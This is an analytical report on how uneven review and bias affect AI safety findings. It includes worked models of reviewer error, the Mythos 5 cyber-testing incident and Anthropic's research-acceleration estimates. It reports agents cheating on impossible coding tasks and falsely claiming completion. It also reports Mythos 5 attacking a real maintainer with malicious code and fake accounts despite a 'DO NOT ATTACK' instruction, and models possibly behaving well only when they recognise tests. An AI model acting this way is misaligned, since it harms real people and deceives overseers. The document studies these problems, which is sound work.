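These results apply only to failures that people can already measure, because an agent has no score to improve when a failure is so new or rare that nobody has written a benchmark for it. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements persist after extensive further training on other tasks, and they checked for lost abilities only in mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions.

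### Errors that reviewers miss

Chen and colleagues' agents cost about $4 an hour, while the human researchers were paid $150. At those prices, a developer can easily buy more findings than its staff can check. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Their paper *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that the errors left after human review will be the ones people are worst at noticing, even if no agent deliberately sabotages the research.

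The argument starts from judgement calls in safety research that have no clear right answer and that people tend to get wrong. For example, a researcher may have to decide how much an honesty test on a weak model reveals about a stronger one. Developers train agents partly on human approval, which teaches the agents to avoid mistakes that people notice but does nothing to discourage the ones people miss.

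Suppose a batch of findings contains 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. They will catch 74 errors and miss 26. If training then eliminates the obvious errors, the reviewers will catch only 2 and miss 18. The work will look almost free of errors, although the number of missed errors has fallen by less than a third.

Agents may also make mistakes that a human colleague would not think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A reviewer who checks only the test's questions and scores would miss the mistake.

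Their other concern is that many findings can be wrong for the same reason. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a new model is not secretly pursuing its own goals. If each has a 20% chance of being wrong and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if they all depend on an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and would all be wrong if it were, the chance is at least 5%. Agents built from the same model can easily share such an assumption, and so can the people reviewing their work.

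Researchers in most fields can correct this kind of mistake later, when a prediction fails. Bowkis and colleagues think safety researchers have less opportunity to do so, because a developer might discover the mistake only after releasing a dangerous model. Their argument is most convincing for models that could do severe, irreversible harm, since a developer can still fix many smaller faults after release.

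Nobody has measured how common these undetected errors are. Bowkis and colleagues cite evidence that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such tasks 29% of the time. These figures show that agents produce misleading work, but they include only the cases that somebody caught. Bowkis and colleagues propose a better test, in which one team would hide errors in a collection of research and another team would look for them.

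Reviewers who want a system to be safe may approve reassuring findings more readily than alarming ones. If a developer then trains its agents on those approvals, the agents may learn to make mistakes that make systems look safer than they are.

### Who gains from "safe" and who from "unsafe"

In internal review, a developer's staff check a finding before using it to decide whether to release a model. A team with a release date usually hopes to hear that the model is safe, because an alarming finding can mean weeks of retraining. The team therefore has a reason to accept false reassurance, which is a finding that a model is safe in some respect when it is not.

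Deadlines can make checking uneven even if nobody on the team prefers a particular answer. Suppose a model has passed 20 tests and failed one, with three days left before release. The team will probably spend those days rechecking the failed test, because that result is holding up the release. It has no such reason to recheck the 20 passes.

The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test some of its latest models. Testers had six months for GPT-4, released in 2023, and one of them told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. Faster tests need not be worse, but automation saves less time on the judgements that Bowkis and colleagues worry about.

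Other people may benefit from alarming findings. A researcher known for discovering dangerous behaviour gets more attention for reporting a new example than for reporting that a model behaved well. She therefore has a reason to accept a false alarm, that is, a finding that a model is unsafe in some respect when it is not.

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) made a version of this criticism in *Lessons from a Chimp*. They compared research on AI scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, with 1970s attempts to teach apes sign language. Some of the ape researchers believed the animals were using language, but closer study suggested they were often copying their trainers. Summerfield and colleagues saw similar weaknesses in the scheming research, including reliance on anecdotes, a lack of control conditions and a readiness to describe models in human terms. They also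 warned of groupthink, because many of the scheming researchers belonged to a small community that already believed advanced AI was dangerous.

One reply is that reassuring findings need the stricter standard. Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that people should scrutinize every claim of safety as though it were false, because a mistake could be catastrophic. This is a good reason to demand more evidence before releasing a model, but not to skip the control group when a result is alarming. A false alarm can send researchers after the wrong problem and make people less willing to believe the next warning.

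Navaie also found that none of ten alignment papers cited an independent replication or outside audit of its main claim. With so few papers, the true share that cite one could be as high as 28%. He coded all ten himself while proposing rules that would require such checks, so he presumably welcomed the result. The full study is due to include a second coder.

Summerfield and his co-authors warned that researchers accept alarming findings too easily, while Bowkis and colleagues, who worked at the same institute, warned that researchers may accept reassuring ones too easily. Knowing where someone works is therefore not enough to tell which answer they want.

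### A model that attacked a real programmer

In a July 2026 test, UK AISI researchers asked several models to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute reports that in ten of the 122 runs, an agent took unauthorized action against real people or organizations on the internet. There were 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code.

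Both organizations that investigated had something to lose. The institute had deliberately left the internet connection on, so it would look better if the model were to blame, while Anthropic would benefit if the problem lay in the test. In August, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quoted Anthropic as saying that the incident showed the need for a wider conversation about evaluating AI agents safely. But the company did not put all the blame on the test. Its report *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

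Mythos 5 had referred to its targets as "personas", so it may have taken them for characters in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation for the institute in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. They edited the summary that the model was using as its memory, adding facts suggesting that the maintainer was a real person, and let the model continue in a simulation. With about four added facts, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person. But it continued attacking in every sample, even with 16 added facts. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

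This is the kind of controlled comparison that Summerfield and colleagues wanted. It counts against the simple explanation that the model attacked only because it lacked evidence that its target was real. It doesn't rule out that the model still thought it was in a simulation, which was true in these follow-up experiments.

Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5 engaged in motivated reasoning. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because his project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though human programmers who use such assistants keep the same kind of file. The researchers listed 15 clearly invalid arguments that models gave, and all of them favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable.

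The pattern is striking, but the researchers knew that the maintainer was real, and people find it easier to spot a bad argument when they know its conclusion is false. Someone who did not know the answer could judge the arguments on both sides more fairly.

Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, did not attack in these experiments. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they realized they were being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues think Opus 5.5 may have improved partly because it recognized the test. If so, its good behaviour gives some false reassurance about how it would act outside a test. They left GPT-6 Astra out of this comparison because it recognized simulations too often for them to trust the result.

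### A speed-up of almost two

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic assessed whether AI was dramatically speeding up the company's research. This matters for safety because a company whose models improve faster has less time to test each one. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic's threshold is progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the work. To meet the threshold, the company must observe or expect that rate, and AI must be a plausible cause. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its review.

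The public report described the acceleration as "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just under 2 and described it as more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a figure of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

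An estimate of 1.97 can accurately be described as "less than two" or "about two," so someone who hopes to stay below a threshold of two can choose the first description, and someone who wants to raise the alarm can choose the second. If the standard error is 0.3, there is about a 46% chance that the true figure is above 2, so readers need both the estimate and its uncertainty.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In a companion study, METR estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

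METR also published results pointing to a smaller increase. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the main benchmark analysis gave an estimate of 1.9, while other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from other developers gave 1.4.

It is hard to say who wanted which answer. Rapid progress could please Anthropic's investors, but crossing the threshold would be an unwelcome sign of risk. METR might gain attention from an alarming result, but it depends on companies for access and acknowledged that it could lose some of that access by criticizing redactions. Mowshowitz says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. If he is right, the finding contradicted the reviewers' prior beliefs, which should have made them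 check it more closely whatever they hoped to find.

In a securities filing a few days before METR published its review, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's companion study that the company had already crossed it. In an amended filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

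### The checks and the missing comparison

The two findings went through different checks:

| | July cyber-testing incident | Acceleration at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Access to evidence | A few researchers at the institute and Anthropic read the full transcripts | METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, examined internal data and held about 15 interviews |
| New tests | The institute replayed the incident with added facts and tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios | METR reanalysed benchmark scores but did not try the unreleased models |
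| Other explanations considered | The model thought its targets were simulated, or newer models recognized the test | More computing power, other causes besides AI, or an unusually slow earlier period |
| Second opinion | Anthropic published its own analysis, and the institute is sharing the transcripts with METR | METR formed its own view of Anthropic's conclusion |
| Conflicts of interest | Each organization was investigating its own test or model | One METR team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague reviewed that person's work |
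| Gaps | The institute and Anthropic discussed their findings, so their analyses were not fully independent | Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities |

The public can check less of the acceleration finding. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible and would apply whether or not the evidence was welcome.

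Neither case proves that anyone reviewed the evidence unfairly. Both findings were alarming and received a lot of attention, but detecting asymmetric scrutiny would require knowing how carefully the same reviewers check reassuring results from similar tests.

The difference in effort between METR's reviews of two parts of the August report is weak evidence of what METR wanted to find. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their review "relatively lightweight". They worked only from the company's internal report, while their colleagues spent eleven weeks on acceleration. But METR had agreed to the lighter review before Anthropic announced broader access for evaluators, and the two reviews addressed different questions.

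A developer could allow a fair comparison by logging every finding, including those that nobody questioned. Each entry would record who reviewed the finding, what she had predicted, what she stood to gain or lose, how long she spent, which checks she ran and which faults she found. It should also record whether she chose each check before or after seeing the result.

Suppose the log shows that reviewers spend six hours on each failed test and 20 minutes on each pass. They might have good reason to think that most failures are errors in the test. The developer could check this by having them spend six hours on each of a random sample of passes. If the passes contain as many errors as the failures, the reviewers have been spending their time badly, either because they were mistaken about where the errors were or because they wanted the model to pass.

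The developer could get stronger evidence by planting errors. It could adapt the exercise that Bowkis and colleagues propose by putting the same mistakes into reports with opposite conclusions, then assigning the reports at random to people who want the release to go ahead and people who gain from finding problems. If each group misses more errors in the reports whose conclusions it wants, the predictions in the log would help show whether the groups simply expected different answers.

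Outside auditors could ask for these records. Under an accord signed at the White House in September 2026, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to hire outside auditors. Reuters reported in December that they had until the end of the year to do so. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after that. An auditor who depends on a company for future work has a reason to avoid upsetting it, much as METR has a reason to protect its access. The standards could limit this problem by letting auditors choose a random sample from the full log. An auditor who sees only the incidents a company has already investigated will learn nothing about the reassuring findings it accepted without further checks.

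## A worked model of uneven review over many findings

Suppose a developer tests an AI model for 1,000 properties, such as whether it leaks passwords or admits its own mistakes. Each test produces a report of "safe" or "unsafe". One hundred of the properties have a real problem. The tests miss 30% of those problems and raise false alarms on 10% of the 900 sound properties. These numbers are illustrative.

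| | Real problem | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Safe" report | 30 | 810 | 840 |
| "Unsafe" report | 70 | 90 | 160 |

More than half of the alarms are false (90 of 160), but only 3.6% of the reassurances are (30 of 840). This difference exists before the model includes any bias. Sound properties outnumber faulty ones by nine to one, so even a low rate of false alarms produces more false alarms than true ones.

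### What survives review

Reviewers now accept or discard each report. Even-handed reviewers discard half of the wrong reports of either kind and 10% of the right ones.

Suppose reviewers who want the model to be safe catch 25% of the wrong "safe" reports and 71% of the wrong "unsafe" ones, the rates at which Mahoney's referees noticed an arithmetical mistake in welcome and unwelcome papers. Harsher checking probably also leads reviewers to discard more good work, so suppose these reviewers discard 2% of the correct "safe" reports and 20% of the correct "unsafe" ones. For reviewers who hope to find problems, the rates are reversed. Some numbers in the table are fractions because they are averages.

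| Accepted reports | Even review | Reviewers who welcome "safe" | Reviewers who welcome "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| False reassurances | 15 | 22.5 | 8.7 |
| Correct reassurances | 729 | 793.8 | 648 |
| False alarms | 45 | 26.1 | 67.5 |
| Correct alarms | 63 | 56 | 68.6 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 58% | 68% | 50% |
| Share of reassurances that are false | 2.0% | 2.8% | 1.3% |

Reviewers who welcome "safe" findings accept 50% more false reassurances than even-handed reviewers, and they reject 14 true alarms instead of 7. But the alarms they accept are more reliable, because they have rejected most of the false ones. A manager who follows up accepted alarms will find that 68% are real, compared with 58% under even review, and may conclude that the reviewers are doing an excellent job.

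Counting all the mistakes together would give the same impression. Even-handed reviewers accept 60 wrong reports, and biased reviewers accept about 49. The biased reviewers accept fewer because they are good at catching false alarms, which are the most common mistake in the example. But they do worse on the mistakes that could lead to the release of an unsafe model.

Reviewers who welcome a finding of "unsafe" accept fewer than nine false reassurances. But they also discard 162 correct reassurances, twice as many as even-handed reviewers do, and half of the alarms they accept are false.

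In the table, a discarded report leaves the question open, but a team in a hurry might treat a discarded alarm as an all-clear, since nothing then blocks the release. In that case, 22 real problems would pass as safe under even review (15 false reassurances and 7 lost alarms), compared with 36.5 when reviewers welcome a finding of "safe". Repeating the test after each discarded alarm would help, but the tests miss 30% of problems, so about four of the 14 lost problems would still pass the second time.

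### Ten reassuring reports

An accepted "safe" report is evidence of safety because a sound property is more likely to produce one than a faulty property is. The strength of the evidence is the ratio of those two chances:

even review: (729/900) / (15/100) = 5.4

reviewers who welcome "safe": (793.8/900) / (22.5/100) ≈ 3.9

Without review, the ratio would be (810/900) / (30/100), or 3. Biased reviewers therefore raise it, but by less than half as much as even-handed reviewers do.

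A developer that wrongly believes its review is even will treat each accepted report as favouring safety by 5.4 to 1, when the correct ratio is 3.9 to 1. This hardly matters for a single report. Starting from odds of 9 to 1 that a property is sound, the developer will put the remaining chance of a problem at 2.0% after one report, when it is 2.8%.

The mistake grows with the number of reports. If ten independent tests of the same property all produce accepted "safe" reports, the developer raises 5.4 to the tenth power and gets odds of about 21 million to 1. The correct figure is about 860,000 to 1, so the developer overstates the evidence by a factor of about 25. If the ten reports instead concern ten different properties, and the release is safe only if all ten are sound, the chance that at least one has a problem is 24%, but the developer will think it is 18%.

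Odds of 860,000 to 1 are suspect because ten tests of one property are unlikely to be independent. Suppose there is a 2% chance that all ten share a flaw that makes them report "safe" whether or not the problem exists. A reviewer who misses the flaw in one report will presumably miss it in the other nine. Even-handed reviewers miss it half the time, which leaves a 1% chance that ten false reassurances pass review. This limits the odds in favour of safety to 100 to 1, however many tests share the flaw. Reviewers who welcome "safe" miss the flaw three times out of four, which lowers the limit to about 67 to 1.

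Shared flaws can be hard to spot by comparing reports. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a group of papers can depend on one another even when no two of them seem related.

### More reports than anyone can check

So far the reviewers have looked at everything. Suppose they have time for only 200 thorough reviews. If they start with the alarms, they will use 160 and have 40 left for the 840 reassurances.

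Now suppose AI agents produce ten times as many reports with the same error rates. The 200 reviews then cover an eighth of the 1,600 alarms. Nobody checks the 8,400 reassurances, of which 300 are false. This would happen even if the reviewers preferred neither answer.

Reviewers could try to look at every report more quickly. If a thorough review takes six hours, 200 of them take 1,200 hours. Spread over 10,000 reports, that time allows about seven minutes each. Bowkis and colleagues warn that pressure to get through large amounts of AI-generated work will make reviewers even less likely to catch its mistakes.

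Starting with the alarms can still be the right policy. It depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Write *F* for the cost of accepting a false alarm and *M* for the cost of accepting a false reassurance, and suppose that a thorough review always finds the truth. On average, one review then saves

reviewing an alarm: (90/160) × *F* ≈ 0.56*F*

reviewing a reassurance: (30/840) × *M* ≈ 0.036*M*

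Reviewers should check alarms first only if 0.56*F* is larger than 0.036*M*, that is, if a missed problem does less than about 16 times as much harm as a false alarm. The threshold stays the same if thorough reviews catch only some of the errors, as long as they catch the same share of each kind.

If a false alarm delays a release by a week, for example, checking alarms first is right for problems that do less harm than a 16-week delay. That probably includes a model that sometimes gets a date wrong, but probably not one that helps people break into hospitals. A developer can therefore sort its reports by the harm a mistake would do, and check reassurances about the worst dangers before alarms about trivial ones.

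The threshold also depends heavily on how common problems are:

| Real problems per 1,000 properties | Share of alarms that are false | Share of reassurances that are false | Alarms first if a missed problem costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93% | 0.3% | 278 false alarms |
| 100 | 56% | 3.6% | 16 false alarms |
| 300 | 25% | 12.5% | 2 false alarms |

Checking reassurances is mostly a waste of time when problems are rare, because nearly every reassurance is right, but it is hard to justify checking them last when problems are common. A developer that checks only alarms will not find out how common problems are, so it should also check some reassurances at random.

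Forty reviews aren't quite enough to reliably find a false reassurance. A random 40 of the 840 reassurances would have a 23% chance of including none of the 30 false ones, and if all 40 turned out to be correct, the true share of false ones could still be as high as 7%. About 80 reviews would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. With 8,400 reassurances and the same share of false ones, 83 reviews would give the same chance. A developer with 200 reviews to spend could therefore set aside 80 for a random sample of reassurances, however many reports its agents produce.

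### How many people check only the surprising result

The gap between 25% and 71% comes from 26 referees and one mistake, which is a weak basis for any forecast. *There must be an error here!* (Ferman and Finamor, 2025) uses a simple formal model of selective checking to measure the same kind of gap in a much larger group.

Ferman and Finamor studied applicants for research jobs at the World Bank as they completed a coding task. Applicants first read the results of six real trials in which matching lessons to pupils' level had raised test scores by between 0.08 and 0.16 standard deviations. They then analysed data from an invented trial of the same idea in two states. In the instructions for the data, 99 was the code for a missing score. Anyone who forgot to remove the 99s would find that the lessons had clearly helped in one state (by about 0.15) and clearly done harm in the other (by about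 0.16). With the 99s removed, the effect was close to zero in both. Ferman and Finamor randomly chose which state each applicant analysed first.

The model sorts people into four types: those who always spot the error, those who never do, those who spot it only when it produces an unexpected result, and those who spot it only when the two states' results conflict. Among applicants who saw the expected result first, only those who always spot the error should notice it straight away. Among applicants who saw the unexpected result first, those who check only surprising results should notice it too. The difference between the two groups' rates of noticing the error in the first state therefore estimates the share of people who check only surprising results. The second state provides another estimate, because people of this type who saw the expected result first should notice the error when they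 reach the unexpected one.

Among 788 applicants who had shown that they could run the analysis, 7.8% noticed the error at once even though it gave the result they expected. With both estimates combined, another 1.4% noticed it only because the result was unexpected, 0.5% noticed it only because the two results conflicted, and about 90% never noticed it.

That makes people 18% more likely to catch the error when it surprises them, but the evidence is weak. The result narrowly misses the usual standard of significance on a two-sided test (p = 0.051), although it passes the one-sided test that Ferman and Finamor had planned. It also depends mostly on the second state, which they had not planned to use. Their planned comparison gave an estimate of 1.0 percentage points with a standard error of 2.0, which is compatible with no effect.

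The applicants presumably wanted a job more than they wanted the lessons to work, so this is prior-driven scrutiny. Ferman and Finamor suggest that researchers would be similarly slow to question favourable results, but they did not test that. Better programmers noticed the error more often but showed no sign of being less uneven about it. The estimated gap was larger among them, though not significantly.

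The model also shows which people cause the bias. Suppose a share *e* of studies contain a coding error that moves the estimate by *d*, up or down with equal probability, and that upward errors give the expected result. Let *a* be the share of people who always catch the error and *c* the share who catch it only when it surprises them. Upward errors survive with probability 1 − *a*, and downward ones with probability 1 − *a* − *c*. Averaged over all studies,

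bias = ½*ed*(1 − *a*) − ½*ed*(1 − *a* − *c*) = ½*edc*

The result doesn't depend on the share of people who always check. More of them would mean fewer wrong studies, but only the selective checkers shift the average in one direction.

In one large replication project that Ferman and Finamor cite, a quarter of recent papers in leading economics and political science journals had coding errors. With *e* = 0.25, *d* = 0.15 and their figure of 0.014 for *c*, the average bias is about 0.0003 standard deviations. Even setting *d* to 0.46, the gap between Mahoney's two groups, would give only about 0.009. Both are tiny next to the effects of 0.08 to 0.16 that the real trials found. Selective checking for coding errors seems unlikely to distort a whole literature much, although any single study that contains one may be badly wrong.

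Different catch rates also change the 1,000-property example. The next table shows how many of its 30 false reassurances would survive if reviewers checked them as they check welcome or expected results, and how many would survive if reviewers checked them as they check unwelcome or unexpected ones. The middle row uses the antibiotic trial that Emerson and colleagues sent to surgeons for review, in which the reviewers preferred a positive result.

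| Source of the rates | Errors caught in preferred or expected results | Errors caught in the other kind | False reassurances left at the lower rate | False reassurances left at the higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahoney | 25% | 71% | 22.5 | 8.7 |
| Antibiotics trial | 8.2% | 17% | 27.5 | 24.9 |
| Ferman and Finamor | 7.8% | 9.2% | 27.7 | 27.2 |

At the rates from the two larger experiments, reviewing good news as strictly as bad news would remove fewer than three of the 30 false reassurances. If those rates are closer to the truth, a developer should worry first about how thorough its review is.

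Ferman and Finamor are particularly concerned about placebo tests, in which economists check their method by looking for an effect where there should be none. Finding nothing is both the expected and the welcome result, so economists have little reason to ask whether a coding mistake produced it. Many safety tests have the same problem. If a bug stops a model from using its tools, the model will do nothing harmful and will pass the test.

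### Which way published errors lean

If scientists check unwelcome results more carefully, the mistakes that reach print should favour the results they wanted. Psychology papers usually report a test statistic next to each p-value, so a reader can look for this pattern by recalculating the p-values from the statistics and checking whether they match the reported ones.

Bakker and Wicherts (2011), in *The (mis)reporting of statistical results in psychology journals*, recalculated results from 281 articles. About 18% of the results were misreported, and around 15% of the articles had at least one conclusion that changed between significant and nonsignificant when recalculated. The errors were "often in line with researchers' expectations". To find out where the errors came from, Bakker and Wicherts asked the authors for their raw data, but only 24% shared it, according to a passage quoted in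 *More bad news* (2011), a post on Andrew Gelman's blog.

Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, later used a program called statcheck to do the same for a much larger sample of 258,105 results from eight journals. According to the results' own test statistics, 1.56% of those reported as significant should have been nonsignificant, and 0.97% of those reported as nonsignificant should have been significant. Because journals print far more significant results than nonsignificant ones, these rates amount to roughly 3,100 results wrongly reported as significant and 500 wrongly reported as nonsignificant. Correcting them all would lower the share of significant results from 76.6% to 74.4%.

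The cause of this lean is unclear. Nuijten and colleagues offer three explanations. Researchers may fail to double-check significant results because they expected them, which would be asymmetric scrutiny. They may round p-values down on purpose, as about 20% of psychologists in one survey admitted to having done. Or they may make mistakes equally in both directions, and journals may then publish the papers in which the mistakes made results look significant.

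The program also has no information about what the researchers predicted, and some of them were hoping for a nonsignificant result. When the test statistic and the p-value don't match, it can't identify which is wrong. If someone types 1.203 when the test statistic was 12.03, the program will flag a correct p-value. We would expect these findings if researchers check unevenly, but they would look much the same if researchers checked every result with equal care and journals selected which ones to publish.

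Selection by journals has its own formal models. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (2016) models scientists repeatedly testing a claim, and finds that false claims can become accepted as facts when positive and negative findings are published at different rates. McElreath and Smaldino, however, modelled a group of scientists testing many hypotheses at once and concluded that selective publication can help under certain conditions. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* accepts that selective publication keeps researchers from flocking to questions whose answer is probably no, but is sceptical of the other claimed benefits.

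Uneven review has a similar effect if discarded reports disappear. Alarms made up 16% of the original 1,000 reports. They make up 13% of the reports accepted by even-handed reviewers, and 9% of those accepted by reviewers who welcome a "safe" result. An outsider who reads only the accepted reports will think the model set off far fewer alarms than it did.

### A log that could measure the rates

A developer can't work out its own version of these tables from the reports it accepts. The log proposed in the previous section would have to include the discarded ones too, with the reason for each decision. Random rechecks and planted errors could then supply most of the rates that the example had to assume:

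| Rate | How to estimate it |
|---|---|
| Share of "safe" and "unsafe" reports that are wrong | Thoroughly recheck a random sample of each, drawn before anyone reviews them |
| Share of wrong reports that reviewers catch | Plant the same known errors in reports of both kinds |
| Share of right reports that reviewers discard | Slip in reports that are known to be right, and have someone else re-examine a random sample of discards |
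| How often reports fail together | Record which model, code and assumptions each test relied on |

The developer must plant more errors to detect a smaller gap in scrutiny. An 80% chance of detecting a gap between 25% and 71% requires about 15 errors in each kind of report. A gap between 8.2% and 17% requires about 220, and one as small as Ferman and Finamor's requires about 6,200, which no developer is likely to attempt. A modest trial can therefore rule out severe unevenness but can't show that the review is perfectly fair.

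Two reviewers working separately on the same reports can also give a rough estimate of the share of errors they catch, without any planted errors. Suppose one finds ten errors in a batch of "safe" reports, the other finds eight, and four are the same. The second reviewer has caught four of the first one's ten, or 40%. If that is her rate for errors in general, her eight are 40% of the total, so the batch contains about 20 errors, of which the two have found 14. The developer can repeat the calculation for a batch of "unsafe" reports and compare the rates. The method underestimates the total when both reviewers tend to miss the same errors, so reviewers who welcome the same answer are a poor pair.

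The log should also separate checks that the rules require from checks that reviewers choose to make. *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery* (2026) compared eight AI research agents that had to pass enforced checks with eight that did not. The checked agents made 19 verification steps and the unchecked agents made 9. Most of that difference came from one step that the rules required, recalculating the headline numbers from saved inputs, which all eight checked agents did, compared with one unchecked agent. Without that step, the totals were 11 and 8. The unchecked agents did more of some other useful things. For example, they tried to disprove their own claims 17 times and the checked agents did so 10 times, though that difference could easily be chance.

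Required checks are still worth having in a safety review. But if every report must get the same five checks, the log will look even, and the unevenness may move to the optional checks. If reviewers add an average of four checks of their own to each alarm and none to each reassurance, only a separate count of these added checks will show the difference.

Some false reassurances will come to light only after a release, when users run into the problem. The developer should trace each one to the report that called the property safe, and record who accepted that report and after which checks. Users rarely uncover false alarms this way, so for a fair comparison the developer would also have to retest the properties behind a random sample of the alarms it acted on.
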